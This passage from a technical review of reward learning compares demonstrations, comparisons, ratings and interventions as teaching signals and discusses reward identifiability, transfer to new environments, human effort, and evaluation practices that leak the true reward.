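One proposal is to ask people how much they would pay for the better answer. Five people gave over 25,000 such judgments, which they said took 6–10% longer than ordinary comparisons. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on comparisons. The test favours the first model because it was trained on the kind of judgment it was tested on. The payments were also hypothetical. Still, the result suggests that the amounts contain information that the comparisons lack.

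Skalse and colleagues show that people can also supply the missing information without giving numbers, by choosing between gambles. If the teacher chooses the risky path over C, pears can be worth at most 1.08 times as much as apples. Adding this choice to the three comparisons narrows the range of possible reward directions from 25 degrees to about 8.

An expert who takes the risky path gives the same information, because in an unpredictable environment a demonstration is a choice between gambles. This explains why the two papers seem to conflict. Larian and colleagues prove that unlimited perfect comparisons always reveal more than demonstrations, whereas Skalse and colleagues prove that perfect comparisons may not even identify the best policy, which a perfect expert's policy always does. In their proof, Larian and colleagues treat a demonstration as one trajectory that beats others, and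 they tested their methods only in environments without chance events. There, each policy leads to a single trajectory from a given start, so ranking all the trajectories also identifies the best policy. When chance affects the outcome, the expert chooses between averages, and a ranking of individual outcomes doesn't show which average is higher.

The papers also differ in which rewards they allow. When there are only two weights to learn, one for apples and one for pears, most kinds of potential shaping are impossible because no choice of weights could produce the bonuses. Known features therefore remove much of the ambiguity that Skalse and colleagues describe, provided the designer has chosen the right ones.

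### When ambiguity is harmless

After a demonstration of B, 37 degrees of reward directions remain possible, and B is the best attempt under all of them. As long as the robot is choosing between A, B and C, this uncertainty doesn't affect which one it should pick. The third comparison narrows the range to 25 degrees without changing what the robot should do.

Skalse and colleagues turn this into a general test. Ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result. The scale of the reward and potential shaping therefore don't matter for finding the best policy. Most of the sources in their table pass this test in the environment where the data was collected, so failing to identify the reward is often not a practical problem.

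The test assumes that the agent will find the best policy, which reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee. If the robot fails to learn B, it has to fall back on A or C, so their ranking matters, but the demonstration doesn't show which is better. For this reason, Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the order of all policies.

When the remaining rewards lead to different choices, the designer can calculate how large the loss from a wrong choice might be. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, observe that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from those that fit and treat it as the true one. They propose choosing the option whose worst-case loss across the remaining rewards is smallest.

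In the fruit example, the robot has to choose between C and the risky path, knowing only the three comparisons. To make the losses comparable, let the arrow w have a length of 1. The risky path could then be worse than C by up to 0.54, while C could be worse than the risky path by up to 0.28. Lazzati and Metelli's rule therefore selects C. Under the true weights, the risky path is better, but only by 0.07. If a possible loss of 0.28 is too much, the designer needs to ask another question before using the robot.

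### Using a learned reward in a new environment

A reward is supposed to transfer to new environments better than a policy, because an agent that knows the goal can look for a new way to reach it. But several rewards can fit the same training data, and learning the wrong one can be harmless during training yet harmful when the environment changes.

In the simplest case, a feature never varies, so the data cannot reveal its weight. Suppose the robot should avoid trampling flowers, but the orchard where it learns has none. No attempt there tramples any flowers, so any weight for flowers fits the data, even one that rewards trampling them. For every signal they consider, Larian and colleagues prove that if two environments share a reward and the second lets trajectories differ in some way that the first does not, even unlimited feedback in the first leaves open some rewards that feedback in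 the second would rule out. They also mapped the rewards that fitted perfect demonstrations in 200 small grid layouts. In some layouts, the demonstrations narrowed the weights to a small range, while in others they left a much larger one.

A reward function learned from demonstrations can fail when only the probabilities of outcomes change. Suppose the robot can shake a branch, which ends the episode. In the training orchard, fruit falls half the time, for a reward of 3, and the branch breaks half the time, for a reward of −1. The average is 1. A false reward function that assigns −1 to the fruit and 3 to the broken branch has the same average, so an expert would behave identically under both. In a new orchard with stronger trees, fruit falls 90% of the time. Shaking now averages 2.6 under the true reward but −0.6 under the false one, so a robot that has learned the false reward stops shaking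 even though shaking now works better.

Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward can fit all the expert's behaviour in training and still give any average reward to actions whose dynamics differ in the new environment. Perfect and noisy experts both leave this ambiguity because both respond to an action's average reward. A judge who sees the outcomes can remove it by comparing a clip of falling fruit with one of a breaking branch. Combining demonstrations with comparisons can therefore reveal more than either source alone.

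The extreme result requires rewards that depend on where an action leads. If the reward depends only on the current state and the action, it can't be divided between outcomes, so this ambiguity disappears, but potential shaping then becomes the problem. In the peg example, the shaped reward gave 0.9 for arriving above the hole. If moving left takes the arm there, a learner that assigns rewards to actions will assign 0.9 to moving left. If someone then rewires the controls so that "left" leaves the arm where it started, the learned reward still gives 0.9 for every attempt to move left, and the robot will keep trying forever.

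An expert using the rewired controls would resolve this, because she would stop moving left and so show that moving left was never the goal. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions under which experts who pursue the same reward in environments with different dynamics determine that reward up to a constant. Two environments can be enough if they differ in the right ways. But in practice, a learner can only find a reward that approximately explains the experts' behaviour. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) constructs a case in which such a reward performs very badly in a third environment, even though the first two meet the conditions.

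Because demonstrations are hard to collect, it helps to choose carefully which environments to collect them in. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) developed a method that chooses the environment where the next demonstration is expected to reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. They tested it on small, randomly generated environments with a simulated expert whose noise level the learner knew. After 100 demonstrations, they measured the worst loss across 1,000 new environments.

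| How the agent learned | Training environments differ evenly | Training environments differ unevenly |
|---|---|---|
| Reward learned in one environment | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Reward learned by taking ten environments in turn | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Reward learned by choosing among the ten | 0.03 | 0.13 |

A reward learned in a single environment did worse than a cloned policy, so learning a reward doesn't by itself help an agent cope with change. Using ten environments helped a lot when they were all about equally different from one another. When some were nearly redundant, demonstrating in each one in turn wasted demonstrations, and choosing which environment to use next helped more. In another test with 100 mazes, choosing the mazes achieved with 20 demonstrations what taking them in turn achieved with 100.

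The method often chose mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. In open mazes of this kind, she wandered at random, which showed that all the squares she could reach were equally valuable. A demonstration can therefore be informative even when the expert fails at the task.

Larian and colleagues extended the idea to the other signals. Their program first selects environments that together cover as many different constraints on the reward as possible, then selects queries within them. In a set of grid worlds, the learned reward led to perfect behaviour in layouts the learner had never seen, whichever signal the teacher used. The same number of randomly chosen queries left errors in every case. Demonstrations required about four or five environments on average, while stops required up to 12 because each reveals little. But the program had access to the true reward when it selected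 the queries, so the results show how well a teacher who already knows the reward could teach it. A learner that chooses its own queries must first guess which ones will be informative.

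## Which signal works best on the same task, and what does it cost people?

A signal that in theory reveals a lot about the reward can still produce a poor agent, for instance because the teacher makes mistakes or runs out of time. To find out which signal works best, researchers have to hold the task fixed and vary only the signal. Cui, Koppol and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, noted little discussion of how types of interaction compare or how to choose between them. Two broad comparisons have appeared since, and neither found a signal that works best on every task. Both used programs as teachers, so evidence about the burden on people has to come from other studies.

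### Six signals on ten tasks

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* trained agents in ten simulated environments. Six required a robot to run, hop or swim, one used a robot arm, and three involved cars in traffic. A program supplied about 10,000 labels for each signal. Most labels concerned segments of up to 50 steps from agents at different stages of training.

- Ratings. The program divided the range of returns into ten equal bands and scored each segment from 1 to 10.
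- Comparisons. It preferred the segment with the higher return, and skipped pairs that were nearly equal.
- Corrections. An expert policy started again from the segment's first state, and the program kept the result if it beat the original.
- Demonstrations. These were the same expert segments, but the reward model learned to prefer them to random behaviour instead of to the original attempt.
- Descriptions. The program sorted similar pairs of states and actions into 10,000 groups and reported each group's average reward.
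- Descriptive preferences. It picked the better of two such groups.

The researchers trained a reward model on each kind of label and then trained an agent on the model's predictions. In three environments, some signals produced agents as good as the expert. In others, including the swimming robot and a four-legged one, agents did much worse than those trained on the true reward. Descriptions and descriptive preferences usually gave the best results, but demonstrations were best for the swimmer. Comparisons, the usual choice for training with human feedback, had no general advantage.

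The success of descriptions is weak evidence that they would work with human teachers. A list of average rewards for 10,000 small regions is close to a copy of the true reward function, and to provide it, a person would have to assign numbers to sets of joint angles and speeds. The paper acknowledges that descriptions would be hard to collect.

Every signal did worse with fewer labels, but comparisons declined less than ratings and descriptions, which dropped noticeably. The test may have been unfair to ratings and descriptions, because the researchers computed the bands and groups from the full dataset before discarding labels and didn't recompute them for the smaller dataset.

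### Four signals and one hidden reward

*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) tested demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops, separately and together. Its method assumes that all the feedback reflects one hidden reward. A neural network predicts the reward for each action in each state, with a margin of uncertainty, and a second network predicts the action's long-run value, Q. A separate formula for each signal uses these predictions to calculate the probability of the teacher's answers, and training makes the actual answers as probable as possible. The designer doesn't have to decide how many ratings a demonstration is worth, but does have to specify or estimate how often each kind of answer is wrong.

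The formulas for comparisons and demonstrations are versions of the noisy choice model. For ratings, the method learns the thresholds that separate one score from the next. The formula for stops is less familiar. It starts from how much long-run value each action loses compared with the best one available:

Δ(t) = Q(best action) − Q(action taken)

The overseer's annoyance at step t is a running total in which older mistakes count for less:

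B(t) = Δ(t) + ρΔ(t − 1) + ρ²Δ(t − 2) + …

If she hasn't yet stopped the agent, she does so at step t with probability

h(t) = 1 − e^(−λB(t))

where λ measures how unforgiving she is. The probability that she stops it at exactly step t is therefore

(1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t − 1)) × h(t)

Suppose λ and ρ are both 0.5, and a robot arm makes one perfect move followed by two that each lose a point. The overseer's annoyance is 0, then 1, then 1.5. She stops the arm at the second step with probability 39%, stops it at the third with probability 32%, and lets all three moves pass with probability 29%. Because annoyance carries over from earlier moves, a stop at the third step counts against both bad moves. RLIF directly penalises only the last step before a takeover. Both methods count it in the agent's favour when the overseer does not intervene.

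Baur and colleagues used three small grid worlds and three standard control tasks: swinging up a two-link pendulum, balancing a pole on a cart, and landing a spacecraft. In the first test, the learner received 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 256 stops or one demonstration on the grids, and 256 comparisons, 256 ratings, 256 stops or 32 demonstrations on the lander. The second test gave every signal or mixture of signals the same total of 64 labels, or 256 on the lander, and capped the number of demonstrations. In the table, random behaviour scores 0 and a nearly optimal policy trained on the true reward scores 100. Each cell shows the score from the first test, then the score from the second.

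| Task | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59 / 59 | 80 / 45 | 41 / 62 | 84 / 17 | 100 / 62 |
| Grid with a sparse reward | 80 / 70 | 95 / 61 | 59 / 65 | 90 / 15 | 100 / 53 |
| Grid with a trap | 78 / 75 | 47 / 45 | 60 / 59 | 46 / 42 | 95 / 46 |
| Pendulum | 74 / 98 | 100 / 100 | 99 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 98 / 100 |
| Pole on a cart | 92 / 100 | 97 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 97 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
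| Lunar lander | 48 / 48 | 116 / 116 | 57 / 57 | 69 / 69 | 94 / 112 |

Stops were the best single signal for the cliff with 256 labels but not with 64, when their score fell from 84 to 17. The learner that used all four signals scored highest on every grid in the first test, but it had 385 labels in total. With an equal number of labels, it did no better than the best single signal on any grid, although some pairs of signals did. Demonstrations were far ahead on the lander in both tests, and comparisons were the best single signal for the trap.

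Small gaps in the table mean little. On the pendulum, comparisons scored 98 with 64 labels but 74 with 256. Extra labels shouldn't make a learner worse, so part of the difference must come from tuning or chance. On the grids, the standard error of an equal-budget score is often around 10 points.

Maps of the learned rewards help explain why the best signal changes. After demonstrations, the learner was confident about the squares on the expert's path and uncertain about most others. Comparisons covered more of the grid but sometimes led the learner to overrate squares that agents often passed through on the way to the goal. Ratings identified the goal but gave little information about the squares around it. Stops showed which areas were dangerous but not where to go instead.

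### A more accurate reward can train a worse agent

Both studies found that the reward model closest to the true reward often doesn't produce the best agent. This matters because testing a reward model takes much less computation than training an agent on it. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, the correlation between learned and true rewards predicted an agent's performance poorly. Demonstrations produced a nearly expert humanoid robot even though the learned reward correlated weakly with the true one. For the four-legged robot, the correlation was high but the agent was mediocre.

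Potential shaping explains some of this, since two rewards can look different and still have the same best policy. But Baur and colleagues still found mismatches when they used a distance measure that ignores shaping and scale. On the grid with a cliff, ratings gave a reward closer to the true one than demonstrations did (distances of 0.59 and 0.65, where 0 is a perfect match), but the agent trained on ratings scored 41 and the one trained on demonstrations scored 80.

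An average over many states also hides where a model's errors are. A model with small errors everywhere may still rank the important actions correctly, while one that is right in almost every state may overrate a single exploit. A developer therefore has to train agents on each signal to find out which works best.

### Teachers make different mistakes with different signals

A person who can easily tell which of two landings is better may crash when she takes the controls. Her β, the reliability in the choice formula, should therefore be higher for comparisons than for demonstrations. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that earlier work usually gave every signal the same fixed β, and they instead estimated it separately for each signal. They told the person which reward to pursue, recorded her feedback, and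 chose the β that made this feedback most probable. The learner then used that β when the reward was unknown.

Overestimating β does more damage than underestimating it. Suppose a person mistakenly prefers an attempt worth 2 to one worth 3. At β = 1, the true reward gives this mistake a probability of 27%, so the learner can still treat that reward as plausible. At β = 10, the probability is about 1 in 22,000, so the learner will abandon the true reward for almost any other that explains the mistake. If the person never makes mistakes, the true reward remains among the best explanations at any β, and a low value only makes the learner's conclusions more tentative. Ghosal and colleagues recommend underestimating β when its value is uncertain.

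Real mistakes also follow patterns. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who demonstrated short-sightedly and paid too much attention to the most intense moments. With a fixed β of 1, the robot missed 37% of the possible improvement over random behaviour. It missed 11% with an estimated β and 5% with a perfect model of the person's biases. But estimating β didn't help with people who were too optimistic about what would happen next. Such optimism distorts demonstrations because they require planning, but it needn't affect a choice between two finished attempts.

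The best signal to ask for also depends on how reliable the person is. When Ghosal and colleagues gave all signals the same β, demonstrations were the most informative for a reliable person and comparisons for an unreliable one. Someone who picks almost at random from thousands of possible trajectories will usually produce one that reveals little. A comparison limits her to two options, which the learner can choose so that her answer will be informative. The advantage demonstrations have during the first few queries in idealised tests therefore depends on a competent demonstrator.

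Seven people then gave feedback on a small grid, where the controls sometimes slipped to make demonstrating difficult. Their comparisons were almost perfect, so estimating β made little difference to what the robot learned from them. Estimating β improved learning from their demonstrations, and it helped most when the robot chose which signal to ask for. Seven people are enough to illustrate the problem but too few to establish typical values of β. The calibration also requires people to pursue a reward that someone else invented, and it may be hard to get them to do that.

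The two larger comparisons seem to disagree about how much errors in demonstrations matter. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, noise reduced the accuracy of rewards learned from ratings and comparisons more than that of rewards learned from demonstrations, and descriptions were the most robust. In Baur and colleagues' tests, bad demonstrations were the most damaging. Their simulated teachers became far less reliable than the learner assumed, and on the grid with a sparse reward the scores fell as follows:

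| Signal | Reliable teacher | Unreliable teacher whom the learner trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 80 | 20 |
| Demonstrations | 95 | 10 |
| Ratings | 59 | 30 |
| Stops | 90 | 20 |

When the learner had all four signals, spoiling the comparisons, ratings or stops left it with at least 90% of its usual score on every grid, while spoiling the demonstrations left it with 38% to 77%.

The two studies simulated different kinds of error. The first added random variation to an expert's recorded states and actions, and its learner only had to prefer the result to random behaviour, which it can still do when the expert is slightly noisy. The second made the demonstrator act almost at random while the learner assumed β = 10, so each step counted as strong evidence for the wrong reward. Neither study shows how much noise people add to each signal. For example, the first flipped mainly comparisons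 between similar segments, so it left out people who misread the question or click the wrong button.

### What people find difficult

Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, asked online workers to teach in four ways. Of the 150 they recruited, 144 completed the study, half with a lunar lander game and half with captions for photographs. Each person answered five questions in each of the four ways. The paper's names for these ways of teaching are easy to misread, because "categorising" means the good/bad evaluation that trains systems such as TAMER, while "evaluating" means finding the part of an attempt that matters most.

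| Researchers' term | Signal | Lunar lander | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing | Demonstration | Fly the lander with four keys | Type a caption |
| Categorising | Evaluation | Give a video a thumbs up or down | Give a caption a thumbs up or down |
| Sorting | Preference | Pick the better of two videos | Pick the better of two captions |
| Evaluating | Critique of part of an attempt | Mark the best part of a video | Mark the parts of the photo that justify a caption |

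People rated marking the important part as the most mentally demanding, frustrating and unnecessarily complex method in both tasks, and it took the longest. Giving a thumbs up or down and demonstrating were generally the easiest. In the lander game, comparing two videos took longer than flying the lander or judging one video, and people were less confident in their answers. People liked demonstrating best in that game, but preferred giving a thumbs up or down for photographs.

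This result is evidence against the common assumption that comparing is always easier than demonstrating. This is partly because the lander has only four keys, whereas a robot arm with many joints is much harder to control. A comparison also requires watching two videos. Shah and colleagues found that people compare two items faster than they score them, but their participants had to give numbers rather than a simple thumbs up or down, so the two results don't contradict each other.

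An objective measure of effort gave different results. While teaching, people had to press a key whenever a circle turned pink, and a slow reaction suggests that the main task is occupying their attention. In the lander game, they reacted more slowly while flying than while giving a thumbs up or down. With photographs, they reacted fastest while marking the important parts, even though they called that method the most demanding. Koppol and colleagues suggest that its slower pace may have left more time to watch the circle. The study shows which methods people find comfortable, but it can't show which produce the best data because no agents were trained on the answers.

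### Seconds, minutes and waiting

Comparisons can be very quick. Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do a backflip using comparisons that took at most four seconds each on average, and their cost estimate for Atari games works out at about 0.7 cents per comparison. These comparisons were between short clips of simple movements, and comparing two long chatbot answers or research proposals takes much longer.

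People may also have to wait for the next question. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), a robot learned from demonstrations and then from comparisons, and the program took about 45 seconds to generate each pair to compare. Several participants complained about the delay. Although participants had trouble controlling the robot, they didn't find this system significantly easier to use than one that learned from demonstrations alone.

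The time a demonstration takes depends on the controls and on how much of the task the person has to show. In *How to Train Your Robots?* (2025), 12 students practised until they felt ready to record five successful demonstrations. They needed less practice to guide the arm by hand than to operate it remotely. *Enabling Robots to Identify Missing Steps in Robot Tasks for Guided Learning* (2023) had people use virtual reality to demonstrate only what the robot didn't yet know, such as an extra step before it could put a plate in a drawer. These partial demonstrations took 61% less time than full ones, but the study had only five participants, all doctoral students.

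The teacher may also have to wait for the robot to learn. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) measured the time from the start of teaching until the robot did the task alone. This took about 10 minutes with either behavioural cloning or the paper's own method. Two other methods took over 15 minutes on average because they needed longer to train the policy. People who used behavioural cloning could have corrected part of the robot's movement, but after two demonstrations it was still so far from what they wanted that they chose to demonstrate the whole task again.

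### Information per minute

The same number of labels can take very different amounts of working time, depending on the signal. At four seconds each, 10,000 comparisons take about 11 hours. If a demonstration takes two minutes, including putting everything back in place, 10,000 of them take 333 hours. It is fairer to compare signals by how much information they give the learner per minute of human work.

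Koppol and colleagues count the possible answers to each query, which sets a ceiling of 1 bit for a comparison. A demonstration with 50 steps and four possible actions at each has 4⁵⁰ possible answers, which allows up to 100 bits. To get a more realistic estimate, suppose that:

- a comparison takes four seconds, the judge is right 90% of the time, and the learner can't predict her answer;
- a demonstration takes two minutes, and the expert picks the right action 90% of the time and otherwise one of the other three at random;
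- some of her 50 actions are completely new to the learner, and the rest tell it nothing.

Each comparison then provides 0.53 bits, so 15 comparisons a minute provide about 8 bits. Each new action in the demonstration provides 1.37 bits. If all 50 actions are new, the demonstration provides 34 bits a minute, about four times as much as the comparisons. If only five are new, it provides 3.4 bits a minute, less than half as much as the comparisons. The two signals provide about the same amount of information per minute when 12 of the 50 actions are new.

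The answer also depends on the other assumptions. If the demonstrator picks the right action only half the time, each new action provides 0.21 bits, so the demonstration provides less information than the comparisons even if all 50 actions are new. If the judge has to wait 45 seconds for each pair, comparisons provide only 0.65 bits a minute, and a skilled demonstrator matches that with a single new action. The calculation treats all bits as equally useful, although some concern details that don't affect the best policy.

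Two of the studies allow a rough estimate of which signal makes better use of people's time on the lunar lander. In Baur and colleagues' tests, the agent scored 116 after learning from 32 demonstrations and 48 after learning from 256 comparisons. At four seconds each, 256 comparisons take 17 minutes, so demonstrations are the better use of time if each takes no more than about half a minute. People in Koppol and colleagues' study took less time to fly the lander than to compare two videos of it, which suggests that demonstrations are the better choice for this game. But the demonstrations in Baur and colleagues' tests came from a trained program, and people who crash half the time would teach the agent much less.

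## Do methods without a reward function still depend on one?

Methods that learn from people are meant for tasks where nobody can compute a reward. Researchers usually test them on tasks that have a computable reward, because they need a way to score the results. The agent doesn't train on this reward directly, but the reward can still influence the outcome in ways that a designer without a reward function couldn't reproduce.

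### Teachers that can see the reward

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* compared six signals using about three million labels, with 10,000 per signal in each of five separate datasets for each of ten environments. At four seconds per label, people would have taken over 3,300 hours to provide them, so a program generated the labels.

The program relied on the true reward throughout. The researchers first used it to train four expert agents in each environment, then used saved copies of these agents to generate the attempts. The rewards those attempts earned determined the ratings and comparisons, and the best experts supplied the corrections and demonstrations.

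Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, also took demonstrations from agents trained on the true reward. Their simulated judge chose between two clips at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula. Their reward model assumes the same formula, so the judge made the kind of mistakes the model was built to handle. Such a test shows how well a method works if its assumption about people is right, but it can't test that assumption.

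The simulated overseer in *RLIF* probably depended on the task reward too. A value function trained on parts of a standard robot dataset triggered its takeovers. *RLIF* set the rewards in the learner's own starting data to zero, but a value function that can distinguish good walking from bad must have been trained on some reward. The paper doesn't explicitly state that this was the task reward.

The overseer's judgment was also unusually precise. With the paper's typical settings, it took over with 95% probability if the long-run value of the agent's action was less than 97% of that of the expert's. Few people could notice a 3% loss in one movement of a walking robot's joints. RLIF does much worse when the overseer judges poorly, so the real-robot tests, in which a person decided when to step in, are important evidence for RLIF.

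Simulated teachers also never get tired. A person who compares clips for 11 hours may be least careful at the end, when the agent's behaviour is most advanced and hardest to judge. People also react late, and their standards shift with what they have already seen the agent do. A program labels the exact step, and if it uses fixed rating bands, a rating of 7 always means the same thing.

Adding random noise to the labels doesn't reproduce these problems. Independent errors tend to cancel out over thousands of labels, but a tired or increasingly strict teacher makes many similar errors in a row.

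### Choosing settings without a reward

Anyone who trains an agent has to choose hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate and network size, and decide which checkpoint, or saved copy of the policy, to use. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021) point out that researchers commonly make these choices based on reward even in imitation learning, where the reward is supposed to be unknown.

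They tested the alternatives on nine simulated tasks, five with walking or running robots and four with a robot hand. They used behavioural cloning, adversarial imitation and PWIL, which rewards the agent for staying close to the expert's states and actions. For each method and task, they trained agents with 100 random combinations of settings and repeated this five times. They then simulated a designer who tries 25 combinations, picks one without seeing the reward, and finds out afterwards how good it was.

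| How the designer chooses | Does she need to run the policies? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest difference from the expert's actions in recorded states | No | Worse than state distance, but reached 75% of the expert's score in some cases |
| Smallest distance between the states the agent visits and those in the demonstrations | Yes | Best for all three methods |
| States most familiar to a network trained on the expert's states | Yes | Good for walking and running, worse for the hand |
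| Highest return under the reward the method itself has learned | Yes | Usually worse than comparing actions |
| Settings that worked on similar tasks with a known reward | Only on the other tasks | Improved with more tasks, but stayed below state distance |

Selecting both the method and its settings by state distance produced agents that did about as well as the expert on average. But on the hand tasks, each of the three methods did much better when its settings were selected by reward. Results that depend on tuning by reward can therefore overstate what a designer without a reward function would achieve.

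Some clones chosen by reward were even significantly better than their expert, which Hussenot and colleagues consider an artefact of the selection. If 25 clones match their expert on average, and their scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best will score about 20 points higher than the expert. Trying 25 policies and keeping the one with the most reward is a crude form of reinforcement learning.

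Choosing settings by state distance requires running the agent, which behavioural cloning normally doesn't need. The tasks were also favourable, with skilled demonstrators and agents that could observe the full state. Hussenot and colleagues leave poor demonstrations and camera images to future work.

### A comparison tuned on reward

*A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (Drolet, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2024) compared six methods on a simulated two-armed robot that had to fit a part with four holes onto four pegs, with about a millimetre to spare. None of the methods trained on the environment's reward, but a search program used it to choose most of their settings. The program tested each combination of settings at ten points during training, with ten runs each time, and kept the best average reward. The researchers scored the final policies in the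 same way.

Reporting the best of ten tests overstates a policy's success rate. If the true rate stays at 80%, the best of ten tests with ten runs each will average about 97%. Drolet and colleagues chose this procedure because different methods peak at different times. That justifies choosing a checkpoint for each method, but fresh runs of the chosen checkpoint would have given a fairer score.

Tuning mattered most for GAIL, the adversarial method. With tuned settings and no added noise, it scored 0.43 to 0.44 on a standardised scale, slightly above the expert's 0.40. In a separate test, the researchers varied each method's settings by up to 15%. GAIL averaged −1.35, while the other five methods scored between 0.25 and 0.35 and the expert scored 0.29. Longer training would have helped GAIL, but a designer who can't use reward to tune it should expect much less than its best score.

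The study also seems to contradict the case for state distance, because the three methods with the highest rewards were the furthest from the expert on a similar measure, which compared actions as well as states. But these were each method's best policies, and they all scored between 0.40 and 0.45. A measure can separate good policies from bad ones even if it can't rank several good ones.

### Ranking robot policies without running them

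Running every candidate on a real robot is slow and can be unsafe. Kim, Nah and Lee (2026), in *RACE*, rank checkpoints using only recordings of successful attempts that the policy didn't train on:

1. The policy predicts what to do at each moment of a recording.
2. The program divides the difference between the predicted and recorded actions by a threshold. The threshold is low where successful recordings agree closely, as when placing an object precisely, and high where they vary.
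3. A difference within the threshold scores 1. A difference of x thresholds scores e^−(x − 1).
4. The program multiplies together all the scores so far, so a serious mistake also lowers the score of every later step. It then averages these products over the recording.

The full method scores different kinds of movement separately and combines the results, but this example uses only one kind. Suppose policy A copies a 100-step recording perfectly except at step 21, where it is off by three thresholds. Policy B is off by half a threshold at every step. A has the lower mean squared error, 0.09 compared with 0.25. But RACE gives B a perfect score of 1 and A only 0.31, because each of A's steps from 21 onwards scores 0.14. RACE's ranking is right if A drops the object at step 21 and B's small deviations are harmless.

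Kim and colleagues tested RACE on eight simulated tasks, with ten training runs per task and 12 checkpoints per run. They measured each checkpoint's success rate over 200 attempts. The table shows how well each method's ranking of the checkpoints matched their ranking by success rate, where 1 is a perfect match and −1 is the reverse order. Validation loss is the training loss on recordings kept out of training, and off-manifold norm measures how far an action lies outside the range of expert actions in similar states.

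| Source of the recordings | RACE | Validation loss | Mean squared action error | Off-manifold norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstrations | 0.83 | 0.52 | −0.22 | 0.60 |
| Another policy's successful attempts | 0.79 | −0.10 | −0.06 | 0.53 |
| The same policy with noise added | 0.78 | −0.47 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

With expert demonstrations, RACE's first choice was the best checkpoint in 44% of runs, compared with 31% for validation loss. Its top three included the best checkpoint in 75% of runs, compared with 59% for validation loss. RACE's advantage is less certain here than with the other recordings, because the 95% interval around validation loss's value of 0.52 is wide, from 0.01 to 0.93. In 1,800 trials on a real robot arm, RACE's rankings also agreed with the success rates overall, while validation loss ranked the checkpoints of one type of policy in almost reverse order.

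RACE still needs a good deal of human work. On the real robot, it used 30 demonstrations per task for ranking, more than the 20 new ones used for training, and someone had to judge that they were successful. Its results also depend on its settings. Across the simulated tests, its average correlation was 0.80 with settings tuned for each task and 0.69 with shared settings, compared with 0.48 for off-manifold norm. A designer who tunes these settings by measured success needs the trials that RACE is supposed to replace. Kim and colleagues also stress that RACE doesn't estimate how often a policy will succeed, so the top-ranked checkpoints still need real trials. Testing three checkpoints instead of ten, at 30 trials each, would save 210 trials.

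### Clues from endings, resets and success detectors

An agent can learn about the task from the way the experiment runs. Suppose an episode ends when a peg is fully in its hole, or after 100 steps otherwise. The agent gets −1 at every step whatever it does, so the reward itself contains no information about the peg. But inserting the peg at step 20 gives a total of −20 and never inserting it gives −100, so the agent learns to insert it. If every step gives +1 instead, the agent learns not to insert it. In both cases, the information comes from the success detector that ends the episode.

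This affects adversarial imitation because some versions learn rewards that are always positive or always negative. In experiments from *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), agents with positive rewards always continued until the time limit and never learned the task. Negative rewards worked better where completing the task was the only way to end an episode early. Where episodes could also end early in other ways, agents with negative rewards finished sooner than those with more balanced rewards but succeeded less often. In the peg example, if dropping the peg also ended the episode, the agent could drop it immediately and lose only one point.

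*DERAIL* (2020) includes two simple tests for this bias. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or go to a third state that ends the episode. Every step earns +1 in the first test and −1 in the second. A method that always favours early endings appears to work in the second test but fails the first.

A common remedy is to make every episode the same length. The developers of imitation, a software library for these methods, strongly recommend this for evaluation. They note that correcting the bias in the learned reward only lets all algorithms exploit the clue from episode length equally. Christiano and colleagues restarted each Atari game when it ended but hid the ending from the agent, so it experienced one continuous episode.

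Even a fixed episode length can contain information if someone tuned it. In a robot stacking task in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019), stopping every episode at a fixed step could be very effective, but the result depended heavily on the step chosen.

Resets can provide similar clues. If a person moves the peg back to its starting position as soon as it is in the hole, and the software records the reset, the agent has a success signal. Starting each attempt just above the hole also shows the agent where to look. The blogger amy12xx adds in *Reward Leakage in Imitation Learning* that simulation software can pass on extra information about an episode that reveals the reward.

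Using such clues is reasonable if they will also be available in the real task. For example, a walking robot has to stop when it falls over, and a sensor can detect the fall. But the designer should count the sensor as task information and give every method in a comparison the same access to it.

### When is it fair to measure with the reward?

Researchers can test a method with the reward and still keep the reward from affecting the policy. They can do this by choosing the method, its settings and the checkpoint without the reward, then using it only to score fresh runs, as Hussenot and colleagues did when they tested state distance. If the reward is also used to choose the checkpoint or produce the teacher's labels, it affects the policy even if training never uses it directly.

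Choosing by reward can still be realistic if it takes few enough scored attempts. A person may be able to judge a few hundred attempts but not the millions that reinforcement learning might need, which limits Hussenot and colleagues' argument that someone who has the reward could simply train on it. In their study, each agent had 20 evaluations of 50 episodes, so choosing by reward among all the checkpoints of 25 agents takes 25,000 scored episodes. At ten seconds each, a person would need 69 hours to watch them. Scoring only the 25 final policies would take about three and a half hours.

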